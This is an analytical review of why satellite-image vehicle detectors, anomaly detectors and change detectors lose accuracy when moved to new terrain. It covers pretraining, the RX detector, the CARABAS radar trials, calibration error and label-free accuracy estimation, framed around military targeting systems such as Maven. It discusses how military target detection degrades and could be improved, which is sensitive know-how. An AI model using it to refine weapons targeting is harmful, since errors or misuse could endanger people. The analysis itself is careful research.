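There is good evidence that pretraining reduces the number of labels a model needs. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) compared eight pretrained models with a network that started from random weights and used every available kind of data, including radar, elevation and climate. The network without pretraining ranked first on average when trained with all the training labels, but fell to fourth with only 5% of them, behind the three pretrained models that could also combine several kinds of data.

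The same study gives much less support to the claim about new environments. The researchers trained every model on places outside Africa and then tested it in Africa, on tasks such as estimating soil acidity and predicting which mammals live in an area. On four of the five tasks, all the models did worse in Africa than on held-out places elsewhere. The exception was estimating the mass of vegetation. Pretraining covered the whole world but did not make up for the missing African labels.

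The study used images with 10-metre pixels, far too coarse for finding vehicles. Some African soils may also be harder for any model to assess. Still, the study is a direct test of whether global pretraining closes a regional gap, and pretraining did not close it on these tasks.

Text-prompted detectors also avoid the need for local labels. A user types "car" and the model marks whatever fits the word, based on what it learned from captioned photographs. Fang and colleagues found that three such detectors scored between 8.7 and 17.9 AP50 on images of Utah, far below the 53.1 of the weakest detector trained on images of New Zealand. The text-prompted detectors often marked rectangular tanks and boxes as cars. Most of their training photographs were probably taken from the ground, where a car's wheels, windows and number plate are visible.

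General models that can answer questions about images did no better. Of the six tested, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had the highest precision, at 9.2%, and found 27% of the vehicles. Gemini 1.5 Flash found 45%, but only 2.9% of its detections were correct. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and several were small versions built for speed. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so these figures are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do.

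The landmine experiment offers the strongest support for Pierson's view. RF-DETR-L, which kept 91% of its score in the United States, is built on DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large number of unlabelled photographs. But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because a smaller RF-DETR, also built on DINOv2, kept 71%, while the larger Faster R-CNN kept 86% with an ordinary pretrained network of a much older design. The best version of YOLO-Worldv2, which was pretrained to find objects from text, fell from 0.893 to 0.513.

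It is also hard to tell which foundation models are best. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that published results do not give users enough information to choose one. Several of the same researchers then built a common test, described in *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), and used it to compare 100 models on 20 datasets. None of the datasets involved drawing boxes around objects. When the researchers compared any two of the ten best classification models on the same dataset, the margins of error overlapped 73% of the time.

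General vision models were competitive with geospatial ones on ordinary colour images, but the geospatial models did better on images with additional wavelengths. Vehicle detection usually uses colour images, so a model pretrained on satellite data may have little advantage there. Similarly, Gordon and colleagues found that the version of the network DINOv3 trained on satellite images was hardly better than the one trained on pictures from the web.

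*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that model rankings also shifted substantially under most of the simulated changes it tested, such as different sensors or atmospheric conditions. The review *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that geospatial models do not consistently beat networks trained in the usual way on labeled data.

This evidence supports Pierson's claim about labels but not the claim about environments. Pierson also warns that identifying targets for weapons still requires detailed labels, which people must keep up to date as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage.

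### What each remedy needs from the new terrain

The remedies differ most in what developers must collect before they can use them.

| Remedy | Needed from the new terrain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broader training data | Nothing | In Utah, DOTA beat New Zealand training for one detector and was worse for three |
| Unlabelled images | Images | Worse than no adaptation in nine of ten car tests, but better in Africa |
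| Generated images | Images and yes-or-no labels | 4.3 to 23.0 points higher in Utah |
| A few local labels | About 2,000 marked trucks | Somewhat better counts in Brazil |
| Full local training set | Hundreds or thousands of marked objects | Tower score 0.57, compared with 0.09 without local images |

Broader training data is the only remedy developers can apply before they know where the system will be used. It works if the data happens to include terrain similar to the new location. A larger collection is not necessarily more useful. DOTA had about twice as many marked vehicles as the New Zealand set, but only YOLOv8 scored higher in Utah when trained on DOTA, by 8.5 points. The other three designs scored 0.6 to 5.6 points lower.

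The variety of places in the training data may matter more than the number of images. Kamakshidasan and colleagues trained their system on photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, treating each camera as a separate place. Increasing the number of cameras from 53 to 212 raised the score by 11 points. The extra cameras also added photographs, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

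A military can easily obtain unlabelled images, since its satellites can photograph the new terrain in advance, but using them has had mixed results. Fang and colleagues tested five published methods twice each, starting once from New Zealand and once from DOTA. In nine of the ten cases, the detector scored 4 to 24 points lower than the same design without adaptation. The exception, which restyled DOTA images to look like Utah while keeping their labels, gained 3 points. The team was comparing these methods with its own, so it may have spent less effort on tuning them.

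The failures have plausible explanations. Some of the methods train a detector on its own labels for the new images, which can reinforce its mistakes. Others adjust the network until images of both regions produce similar internal features. This reduces the divergence d in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, but it can increase λ if Utah's boulders end up with features similar to those of New Zealand's cars. More than 98% of the windows in both regions were empty, so the methods had mostly background to match and very few vehicles.

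Gordon and colleagues had more success in Africa. Their method adjusts a model just before it makes a prediction. The model reconstructs other known facts about a place, such as its elevation, land cover and rainfall, and the errors guide the adjustment, so no one has to label anything. The method improved results on all five tasks, but for vegetation and two of the soil tasks, the benefit in Africa shrank to almost nothing for the rarest values. For the species task, the benefit was larger for rare species. Nobody has shown which pattern would apply to rare vehicles.

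Unlabelled images also have to come from the place where the system will be used. In the wildlife test, the system adapted itself to each camera using up to 16 unlabelled photographs. Its score fell by about 22 points when those photographs came from a different camera. A military system that adapted to one valley might therefore need new images for another.

Local labels are the most dependable remedy, and the suppliers who retrained Maven's algorithms for Ukraine relied on them. Developers do not know in advance how many labels a detector will need in a new region. *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025), which deals with crop maps, recommends withholding a region from training, then adding labelled examples from it a few at a time and recording how quickly accuracy improves. Military developers could do this in peacetime with regions that resemble the likely place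 of deployment, to estimate how much labelling they will need.

Generated images could in principle fill the gap when no local examples exist. The Utah experiment does not test this, because its generator was trained on real photographs of cars in Utah. If nobody has photographed a missile launcher in the new terrain, the generator would have to combine launchers from one set of images with land from another. Any mistake about how crews park or hide the launcher would then enter the training data.

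### From cars and towers to military vehicles

None of these experiments measured how well a detector finds military vehicles in satellite images of a new region. They make a large loss believable, such as Maven's reported fall from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, which is well within the range of the public results. But they do not show how much a military user should expect a particular detector to lose. On the same American images, landmine detectors lost between 9% and 76% of the score they had achieved on Italian images, depending on their design and training.

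Losses could easily be greater for small military vehicles than for civilian cars, because crews hide them under trees and nets and developers have fewer labelled examples. Losses may be smaller for large objects with a distinctive layout. For instance, the network that searched south-eastern China for missile sites had trained on sites elsewhere in the country and still responded strongly to all 16 in the search area.

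Users also cannot tell from a loss in average precision what kind of errors to expect. In the United States, the largest D-FINE and YOLO11 detectors had almost the same AP50 for landmines, at 0.449 and 0.438. At the confidence thresholds chosen on Italian images, 98% of D-FINE's alarms were correct, but it would give an analyst a misleadingly clean list because it found only 36% of the mines. YOLO11 found 40% of the mines, and 59% of its alarms were false.

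A military retraining a model for a new region is likely to find images of enemy vehicles harder to get than images of the land. It can photograph the region's forests, farms and civilian trucks in every season before a conflict, but it may have few or no pictures of the enemy's vehicles there until the fighting starts, as happened with the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv.

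## Anomaly and change detectors in new terrain

Anomaly detectors seem well suited to a war in which nobody has yet photographed the enemy's vehicles in the local terrain. They need no examples of the object, and a launcher of an unknown type may still stand out from the field around it. Rubaiyat, Vincent and Olson (2025), in *Improved Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection via Unsupervised Subspace Modeling*, point out that users of these methods, some of them military, by definition know little in advance about what they are looking for. Simple change detectors seem just as suitable because they need only an earlier image of the same place.

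Anomaly and change detectors both need a model of normal ground. If the model comes from one landscape and the images from another, the detector may flag ordinary ground and miss real targets.

### The Reed–Xiaoli detector

Irving Reed and Xiaoli Yu published the classic anomaly detector, RX, in 1990. It has four steps and is used most often on hyperspectral images, which record up to hundreds of narrow wavelength bands and can therefore help to tell green paint from leaves.

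1. List the brightness of each pixel in every band. This list is the vector x.
2. Estimate the background from many pixels. The mean μ is their average brightness in each band, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each band varies and how the bands vary together.
3. Give each pixel the score (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), which is its squared distance from the average, measured relative to the normal variation.
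4. Flag every pixel whose score is above a cut-off.

Suppose an image has two bands, each with a standard deviation of 10 brightness units, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. A pixel that is 10 units brighter than average in both bands has an anomaly score of 1.05. A pixel that is 10 units brighter than average in one band and 10 units darker in the other has a score of 20, because normal ground in this image almost never has that combination.

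The formula contains no information about vehicles. A high score means a pixel is unusual compared with μ and Σ, so the score depends on which pixels developers use to estimate them.

### Where the background model comes from

The original method estimates the background from the image it is examining. Global RX uses all of the image's pixels, while local RX uses a ring of pixels around the one it is scoring. Either way, the mean μ and covariance Σ describe the new terrain, so the detector needs no training images of that terrain.

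Not every alarm is useful. In an image that is almost all forest, global RX may flag a small sandy clearing because sand is rare there. Local RX adapts to the surroundings by comparing each pixel with a ring of pixels around it, but users must match the ring's size to the target's. In a tightly parked convoy, some vehicles will also fall inside each other's rings, which makes them look more normal.

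Other detectors learn the background from training images. One example is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Developers train it on ground without targets and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. A network trained only on desert images may reconstruct snow badly and flag it. It can also miss real anomalies if it reconstructs them well. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) demonstrates both effects on images of handwritten digits. Reconstruction errors grew as the images became less like the training data, but the networks still reconstructed some anomalies well.

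In *CL-CaGAN*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how well a learned background carries over to new scenes. They used five small aerial hyperspectral images of places such as Los Angeles and San Diego, with pixels 4 to 17 metres wide. Their network flags whatever it reconstructs badly as anomalous. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5.

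| Source of the background model | Average AUC over the five scenes |
|---|---|
| RX, estimated from each scene | 0.964 |
| Network trained separately on each scene | 0.966 |
| Network trained on one scene only | 0.625 |
| Network retrained on one scene after another | 0.754 |
| Same, with stored samples of earlier scenes | 0.958 |

The average of 0.625 includes the training scene. If the network scored about 0.99 on that scene, as it did in a separate test, it averaged about 0.53 on the other four, hardly better than guessing. RX did not have this problem because it estimated a new background for each scene.

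Storing samples of earlier scenes prevented the network from forgetting them. But the network had trained on all five scenes before the final test, so its score of 0.958 is not evidence that it would work on a sixth. It would first need to train on images of that scene, though the images would not need labels.

A larger benchmark is less informative about new terrain. In *You Only Train Once*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 100 hyperspectral test scenes containing vehicles, boats and buildings, and trained a network that does not need retraining for each scene. Using the first 50 bands, the network had an average AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for global RX. But its main training images came from the same flights as the test scenes, so most kinds of background appeared in both. *Decoupled Complementary Spectral-Spatial Learning for Background Representation Enhancement in Hyperspectral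 Anomaly Detection* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, describes the training data as "aligned with the test scenes".

Even the AUC of 0.980 for RX means that, on average, 2% of normal pixels score higher than a target pixel. That is about 80 pixels in one of the benchmark's 64-by-64-pixel images. AUC also depends only on how a detector ranks the pixels within each scene, so it does not show whether one cut-off will work in all scenes.

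### A fixed cut-off on different ground

A single-band example shows how a fixed cut-off can fail. Suppose the brightness of the training ground follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Developers fix the cut-off at 130, three standard deviations above the mean. With pixels 10 metres wide, one square kilometre contains 10,000 pixels.

| Ground | Mean | Standard deviation | Normal pixels flagged | Flagged per km² |
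|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training terrain | 100 | 10 | 0.13% | 13 |
| More varied | 100 | 15 | 2.3% | 228 |
| More varied and brighter | 110 | 15 | 9.1% | 912 |
| Darker | 70 | 10 | Almost none | 0 |

If the new ground varies 1.5 times as much, the cut-off is only two standard deviations above the mean, and the detector flags about 17 times as many normal pixels. RX squares the distance, so it would flag unusually dark pixels too. Counting those pixels doubles the percentages in the first two rows but leaves the ratio at about 17.

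The darker ground causes the opposite problem. A truck with a brightness of 125 is 5.5 standard deviations above a dark forest's mean of 70, so it stands out clearly, but the detector misses it because 125 is below the cut-off of 130.

Estimating the mean and standard deviation from the new image would correct both errors in this example. Real ground is harder to model because roofs, rocks and sunlit water produce many more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. Their number varies between landscapes, so a cut-off of three standard deviations does not give the same false-alarm rate everywhere.

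### What looks like a change

Even a change detector that simply subtracts one image from another has a model of normal ground, which is an assumption about how much unchanged ground will differ between the two dates.

The user also has to decide what counts as a change. To someone mapping crops, a harvest is a change. To an analyst looking for an armoured unit, it is background, and the new vehicles at the edge of the field are the change. Several ordinary events can produce differences as large as those a vehicle makes:

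- Melting snow exposes patches of dark soil, some of them about the size of a truck.
- A harvest turns a green field into stubble within days and often leaves bales or machinery behind.
- The noon shadow of a 10-metre building in Kyiv is about 30 metres longer in late December than in late June, or 100 pixels in a 30-centimetre satellite image.
- If two such images are out of line by two pixels, a building 20 metres long can produce about 270 pixels of false change along its long edges. A 7-metre army truck covers only about 190.

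A change detector with an alarm threshold that works in a desert, where little changes from month to month, could raise alarms across whole districts of farmland in spring.

Neural networks make fewer of these errors but have not eliminated them. *Generalization-aware Remote Sensing Change Detection via Domain-agnostic Learning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows examples in which several networks marked unchanged cropland as changed because it looked different in another season, and others did the same with roads whose colour differed between the two images. *Next-Frequency Autoregressive Modeling for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (2026) reports that strong seasonal differences in suburban scenes still cause several methods to mark background variation as change or to miss real changes.

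### Vehicles under trees in Sweden

Change detection can work very well where the background is stable. The best military example comes from CARABAS II, a Swedish airborne radar with a wavelength of several metres, compared with centimetres for most radar satellites. Leaves and small branches reflect little of such a long wave, so images of an undisturbed forest hardly differ from one flight to the next and have almost no speckle.

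*Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack* (Palm, Alves and colleagues, 2022) uses 24 CARABAS images of a single 6-square-kilometre area, mostly pine forest. The images show four deployments of 25 military vehicles, each in a different part of the area and covered by six radar passes.

The researchers sorted the images into three stacks of eight, each with matching flight directions, and used the median of the eight values at each pixel as a reference for normal ground. Vehicles occupied any given spot in only two of the eight images, so they had little effect on the median. The software subtracted this reference from each image and flagged differences more than five standard deviations above the average. It then removed specks too small to be vehicles.

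The method found 579 of 600 vehicles, or 97%, and raised 22 false alarms over 144 square kilometres. That is 0.15 per square kilometre, although the study's abstract gives 0.11. The researchers attribute ten of the false alarms to flaws in the radar system and its image processing.

This rate is far lower than the ten false alarms per square kilometre reported for Maven in Ukraine, but the two are not comparable. CARABAS flew on an aircraft and used a wavelength that suits forests. The trial also covered only one landscape, because its 144 square kilometres are the same 6 square kilometres counted 24 times. Each reference apparently included images of the other deployments, and a user searching for new arrivals would not yet have had some of those images.

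Precision was 96% in an area with about four vehicles per square kilometre. It would be about 6% with one vehicle per 100 square kilometres if the error rates stayed the same.

One pass found only 15 of the 25 vehicles and raised six false alarms, while the other five passes over the same deployment each found at least 23. The forest and the vehicles were the same each time, so results can vary considerably even without a change of terrain.

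### Predicting normal ground in optical images

Optical images of farmland are much less stable. In *Anomaly detection in satellite imagery through temporal inpainting*, Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert (2025) trained a network to predict a hidden part of the newest Sentinel-2 image in a series, using the visible part and earlier images taken over about a month. A large difference between the prediction and the real image suggests that something has changed.

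The training images came from more than 10,000 places on several continents. On 150 test images with artificial anomalies, the network averaged an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.904 for RX and 0.803 for a median of earlier images. The median had worked well for CARABAS but was the weakest method here, probably because light and vegetation can change noticeably within a month.

The researchers then applied the methods to images of a crack that opened through olive groves in Turkey during the earthquakes of February 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's anomaly score was below 0.15 before the earthquakes and reached 0.89 afterwards. The RX score reached 0.51 before the earthquakes and only 0.58 afterwards, so only a cut-off in that narrow range would detect the earthquakes without also flagging earlier images. RX and the median mostly picked out field boundaries and differences in lighting.

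Turkey was not in the training data, so this result is encouraging evidence that the network can work in a new region. But it comes from a single event, in images too coarse to show a truck clearly. The method also excludes pixels marked as snow in the satellite data, so the test does not show how it performs during snowmelt. Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert write that the threshold for declaring an anomaly "remains empirical", meaning users have to find it by trial.

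### Change detectors tested across regions

Most recent change detectors are networks trained on labelled image pairs. They can learn to ignore some seasonal differences, but because they depend on training examples, they lose part of change detection's supposed immunity to new terrain. *A Survey of Sample-Efficient Deep Learning for Change Detection in Remote Sensing* (2025) warns that users will meet changes that are absent from the training data, including new categories of change.

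In *FOTBCD*, Moubane (2026) trained the same network separately on France, Texas and Christchurch, New Zealand, to find new and demolished buildings. Zang and colleagues trained seven networks on aerial images of Hong Kong and tested them on two other datasets, one of Google Earth image pairs whose labels ignore seasonal differences and one of an area in Hungary. The table compares detectors on the same test images, using F1 scores for changed pixels. The French scores were converted from the overlap measure in Moubane's paper.

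| Test images | Detector | Training images from the same dataset | Training images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Moubane's network | 0.90 | 0.46 (Texas), 0.51 (Christchurch) |
| Google Earth pairs | STANet | 0.91 | 0.60 (Hong Kong) |
| Google Earth pairs | DonaNet | 0.96 | 0.85 (Hong Kong) |
| Hungary | STANet | 0.51 | 0.25 (Hong Kong) |
| Hungary | DonaNet | 0.58 | 0.46 (Hong Kong) |

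Moubane trained the network in 25 French departments and tested it in others, where it still scored 0.90. Moving to a new part of the same country, with images from the same national survey, did little obvious harm. The low scores came from networks trained in another country on another set of images, so the French result reflects more than whether a place was familiar.

Moubane concludes that training in many kinds of place makes a detector more robust, but the evidence is mixed. In Christchurch, the network trained on French images scored 0.82 and the one trained on Texan images scored 0.70. In Texas, however, the French-trained network scored only 0.46, compared with 0.85 for the network trained there. The paper's table also gives the Christchurch-trained network a score equivalent to 0.84 in Texas, almost as good as local training, but the text describes a large drop, so either the table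 or the text must be wrong.

Zang and colleagues' DonaNet lost 0.11 and 0.12 when trained on Hong Kong, while the six other networks lost between 0.19 and 0.44. DonaNet evens out local differences in brightness and contrast, and it trains on extra image pairs with altered colours and lighting. These steps seem to help, but the Hungarian test used only six small image pairs, and the researchers were comparing their own method with others.

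Terrain explains only part of these losses, because the datasets also differ in resolution and in what their makers labelled as a change. The Hong Kong labels include new buildings, wider roads and construction at sea, while the Hungarian ones include farmland. A network can therefore score lower on another dataset because it correctly applies the definition it learned.

A low F1 score can also come from missed changes rather than false alarms. *Remote Sensing Change Detection via Weak Temporal Supervision* (2026) describes a detector trained on French images that scored 0.67 on French tests and 0.52, 0.11 and 0.05 on three outside datasets. On SPOT satellite images of France, the same method mostly predicted no change, although the changes it did mark were accurate. *Revisiting Change Detection Methods for their Application to Serac Fall Time-Lapse Monitoring* (2026) tested existing change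 detectors, without retraining them, on photographs of a glacier from a fixed camera. The detectors often returned an empty map, which an analyst could easily misread as evidence that nothing had changed.

In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026) tested whether three pretrained networks could use Sentinel-2 images to find land whose crop or land-cover type differed between 2023 and 2024. In each of four US states, they trained the networks in one region and tested them in another. The table shows F1 scores.

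| State | Prithvi | SpectralGPT | SatMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Iowa | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| North Carolina | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| California | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

All three networks did best in Minnesota and worst in California. The study had no networks trained in the test regions for comparison, so it is unclear whether lower scores were due to new terrain or harder terrain. F1 also tends to be higher where changes are more common, which may have raised scores in Minnesota, where many farmers alternate maize and soya, relative to California, where orchards and vineyards stay the same for years. Each network was trained only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

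The changes this task is meant to detect are ones a military user would want to ignore. A network that finds every field where soya has replaced maize scores very well on this measure, but each of those detections would be a false alarm to someone looking for tanks.

### From unusual to military

A correct alarm from these detectors means only that something is unusual or new. Judging whether it is military requires knowing what else is normal there. Pierson describes Chinese systems that monitor the South China Sea for departures from a baseline, such as ships that loiter or change formation. A fishing fleet waiting out a storm could also depart from that baseline.

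Suppose a change detector correctly reports every large truck that arrives in a border district. In January, 20 of the 25 new trucks belong to the army, so 80% of the alarms are militarily relevant. In August, the army again brings 20 trucks, but 180 grain trucks arrive for the harvest, and the share falls to 10% even though the detector has made no mistakes. The rule "new trucks mean troops" would fail in the same way if analysts learned it in a region with few farms and applied it in one with many.

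War also changes what is normal. A peacetime baseline does not include craters, burnt houses, abandoned fields or columns of refugees, so all of these may raise alarms. Updating the baseline during the war removes many of those alarms but can also hide targets, because a launcher that stands in the same place in every recent image becomes part of the baseline. Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert note the same limit in their method, which does not detect slow changes that continue through all the input images.

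Military users can run an object detector on the flagged places to pick out vehicles, but that detector may also fail in terrain it was not trained on. Pierson writes that examples of harmless things often matter as much in training as examples of targets. For a new region, the harmless examples would include local farm machinery, building sites and civilian trucks. Analysts who sort the alarms by hand need the same local knowledge, including what people there normally do at that time of year.

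## Detecting a loss of accuracy without labels

In a new region, users of a detector cannot count its errors directly, because nobody has a list of the vehicles that are there. Checking the alarms measures only precision, which can rise while recall falls, as it did for one of the landmine detectors. Searching for missed vehicles by hand is slow where vehicles are rare. If a detector misses one vehicle in every 5,000 tiles, an analyst has to look through 5,000 tiles, on average, to find one miss.

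Developers cannot measure accuracy without labels, so they look for a substitute that they can calculate from unlabelled images and the detector's output. The obvious candidate is the detector's confidence score.

### The Air Force test of 2021

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition model. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the model performed well when the sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. On data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

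Later accounts of this test tend to leave out details. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense* (2021), a news digest, repeated the original article's phrase "a subtle tweak", although a new sensor, a new angle and a different number of missiles together are a large change. In 2026 Katie Livingstone wrote in Air Force Times that the model had scored 25% "in real conditions", which sounds like a failure in the field, but Simpson was describing a test. The case is good evidence that a military model can be badly overconfident, but not evidence about new landscapes, because the published account mentions no change of terrain. The change of angle might explain much of the loss, since a building detector in the Atlanta tests lost almost its entire F1 score when only the viewing angle changed.

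The account does not give the number of images or explain how the Air Force arrived at the 90%, which was probably the model's average confidence score. The 25% could be the share of alarms that were correct or the share of missiles that the model recognised.

### Calibration error

Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and correctness. Testers sort detections into groups by confidence, find the share that is correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

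calibration error = sum over groups of (share of detections in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

The table shows an invented detector that makes 1,000 detections in its training terrain and another 1,000 in new terrain.

| Average confidence in the group | Detections | Correct in training terrain | Correct in new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 94% | 55% |
| 80% | 300 | 82% | 40% |
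| 60% | 100 | 60% | 25% |
| All: 87% | 1,000 | 87% | 47.5% |

In the training terrain, the calibration error is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0, or 1.2 percentage points. In the new terrain it is 39.5 points, but the confidence scores are the same, so someone who saw only the scores would not notice the increase. If the Air Force model's average confidence was 90% and 25% of its answers were right, its calibration error was at least 65 points.

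Calibration applies only to the boxes a detector draws. If it draws no box around a truck under trees, that truck has no confidence score, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still miss most of the vehicles in an image.

A network can give unfamiliar images high confidence scores because of how it calculates them. Many detectors add up the evidence for a vehicle into a single number, z, and convert it into a confidence of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose z is 4 for a typical truck on sand, mostly because the truck is a dark rectangle with sharp edges. The confidence is then 98%. A dark shed on snow might have twice the contrast and a z of 8, which gives a confidence of 99.97%. The score depends on how far an image lies on the "vehicle" side of a boundary learned in training, whether or not the training data contained anything like that image. Ordinary training includes no examples labeled "unfamiliar".

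Developers can rescale a model's confidence scores to match its accuracy on a set of labelled images, but new terrain may need a different correction.

### Testing for a shift in the images

A shift test checks whether a batch of new images differs from a batch of training images by more than chance would explain. It usually runs both batches through the network and compares their internal features, the numbers that the network calculates just before its final answer. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares one feature at a time. If 80% of training images but only 45% of new images have a feature value below some level, the gap at that level is 35 percentage points. The test finds the largest gap at any level and checks whether it is larger than chance would explain.

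Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried three open-source tools on aerial photographs. They trained three networks to identify scene types in the RESISC45 dataset, then tested them on matching scene types from two independently collected datasets, AID and UC Merced. All three networks lost accuracy. The starting figures differ slightly between the two columns because each comparison used only the scene types shared by RESISC45 and the dataset being tested.

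| Network | RESISC45, then AID | RESISC45, then UC Merced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5%, then 88.2% | 98.2%, then 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7%, then 91.0% | 98.4%, then 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9%, then 93.3% | 98.8%, then 91.5% |

Two of the tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, checked the new images in batches of 16, 32 or 64. Larger batches generally made the shift easier to detect. With ResNet-18 and the UC Merced images, one test in Alibi-Detect already did well with batches of 16, while one in NannyML rarely raised an alarm until the batches were larger. The reported detection rate covers only batches that had shifted, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

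The third tool, PyTorch-OOD, judges each image separately, which would be more useful to an analyst deciding whether to trust a particular detection, but it did much worse. For the same network and images, its six methods had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. At a setting that caught 95% of the new images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which includes satellite images among its tests, treats moderate shifts as harder to detect than severe ones.

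Batches are easy to collect in satellite work because one scene contains many tiles, but large batches make the test too sensitive. With 16 new tiles and a very large set of training tiles, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap must reach about 33 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,500 tiles, the number in Van Etten's Panama scene, 3.5 points is enough. Neighbouring tiles also resemble one another, which makes the test more likely to report a shift where there is none. On whole scenes, the test would probably report a shift almost every time, even when the change does not harm the detector's accuracy.

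An alarm also does not show how much accuracy has fallen. An alarm about the UC Merced images would have been correct for all three networks, but ResNet-18 lost 14 points of accuracy and ViT-B/16 lost 7.

### Measuring the distance between places

A distance can be more informative than a yes or no if larger distances go with larger losses of accuracy. Optimal transport pairs the images in one collection with those in another so that the average difference within pairs is as small as possible, and that average is the distance between the collections. Suppose 60% of the images from one region show farmland and 40% show towns, while the shares in another region are 20% and 80%. The best pairing matches 40% of the images as farmland with towns and the rest with their own type. If a farmland image and a town image differ by 0.5, and images of the same type by 0, the distance is 0.4 × 0.5, or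 0.2. In practice, the difference between two images is calculated from how much their features differ, how far apart their locations are, or both.

*OT on the Map* tested such distances on 152,196 satellite images of 25 countries from the FMoW collection. The researchers trained a network in each country to recognise 62 types of building and land use, then compared its accuracy in another country with that of a network trained there. The table shows how closely each distance followed the loss of accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the distance ranked all pairs of countries in order of their loss.

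| Distance based on | Rank correlation with loss | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Kilometres between places | 0.24 | 9% |
| Image features | 0.46 | 14% |
| Location features (GeoCLIP) | 0.65 | 41% |
| Image and GeoCLIP features | 0.62 | 29% |

GeoCLIP is a network that turns a latitude and longitude into a list of features. Its developers trained it on photographs from Flickr, so places that look alike in photographs tend to have similar features. It needs no images of the new region, so planners could use it before a crisis to rank possible theatres by expected loss of accuracy and decide where to collect labels first.

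But a ranking does not give an error rate, and even the best distance left 59% of the variation in losses unexplained. The study also ignored time. A distance based only on coordinates is the same in June and December, so it cannot warn of snow, a new type of launcher or fresh camouflage. The task was to name the main use of a place, which may depend more on the look of the whole landscape than finding a truck does.

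### Estimating accuracy from confidence and agreement

*Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) examined whether a model's accuracy can be estimated on a new set of unlabeled images. Several methods now give such an estimate as a percentage, and each depends on something staying the same between the old images and the new ones.

Importance weighting reuses the labelled test images from the training terrain, giving more weight to those that resemble the new terrain. If a detector mislabels 5% of patches on sand and 20% on grass, and the new region is 30% sand and 70% grass, the estimated error is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20%, or 15.5%. This works only if a patch with a given appearance is as likely to contain a vehicle in the new terrain as in the old. Most methods of this kind make the same assumption, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*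 (2026). Importance weighting also fails if the new region is covered in snow and the old images contain none, because there are no snow images to give more weight to.

A simpler method uses the model's average confidence on the new images as the estimate of its accuracy, so an average confidence of 90% gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. For the Air Force model, that estimate would have been wrong by 65 percentage points.

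A variant called average thresholded confidence is meant to correct for this. If the model is wrong on 10% of labelled images from the training terrain, developers find the confidence score that 10% of the labelled images fall below, say 0.6. If 25% of the new images score below 0.6, the estimated error rate there is 25%. The scores don't have to match the model's actual accuracy, but the estimate still depends on mistakes getting low scores.

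*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that both methods did badly on a real sensor. The researchers used recordings from a coastal radar at Yantai in China, made over three days in November 2022 as the sea grew rougher and calmer. The radar observed buoys and passing cargo ships, and the researchers added a simulated target. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording of about a minute, and tested each on the other 70 recordings, which gave 560 cases for comparing the estimated error rate with the true one. They averaged the results so that cases with high error rates counted as much as the more common cases with low ones.

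On the simplest task, deciding whether a target was present, the estimate based on average confidence was off by 32 percentage points and the one based on thresholded confidence by 27. Both estimates usually overstated the detector's performance, and their errors were largest when it performed worst, so a monitoring system that relied on them could miss the most serious failures.

An example from the study shows why average confidence can underestimate the error rate. Suppose 20% of the training samples contained a target, and the detector now reports a target in 60% of new samples, with 95% confidence in every answer. Average confidence puts the error rate at 5%. But if targets still make up 20% of the samples, at least 40% of the answers must be wrong. Zang, Lin and colleagues propose a method that uses this mismatch to estimate the error rate. It changes the detector's answers until the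 share of targets is back to 20%, choosing the changes that give the lowest average penalty across all answers, and takes that average as the error rate. Here 60% of the answers keep their label with a penalty of 0.05 each and 40% switch with a penalty of 0.95 each, so the estimate is 41%. On the radar data, this method's estimate was off by only 4 percentage points, and a refined version's by 2.

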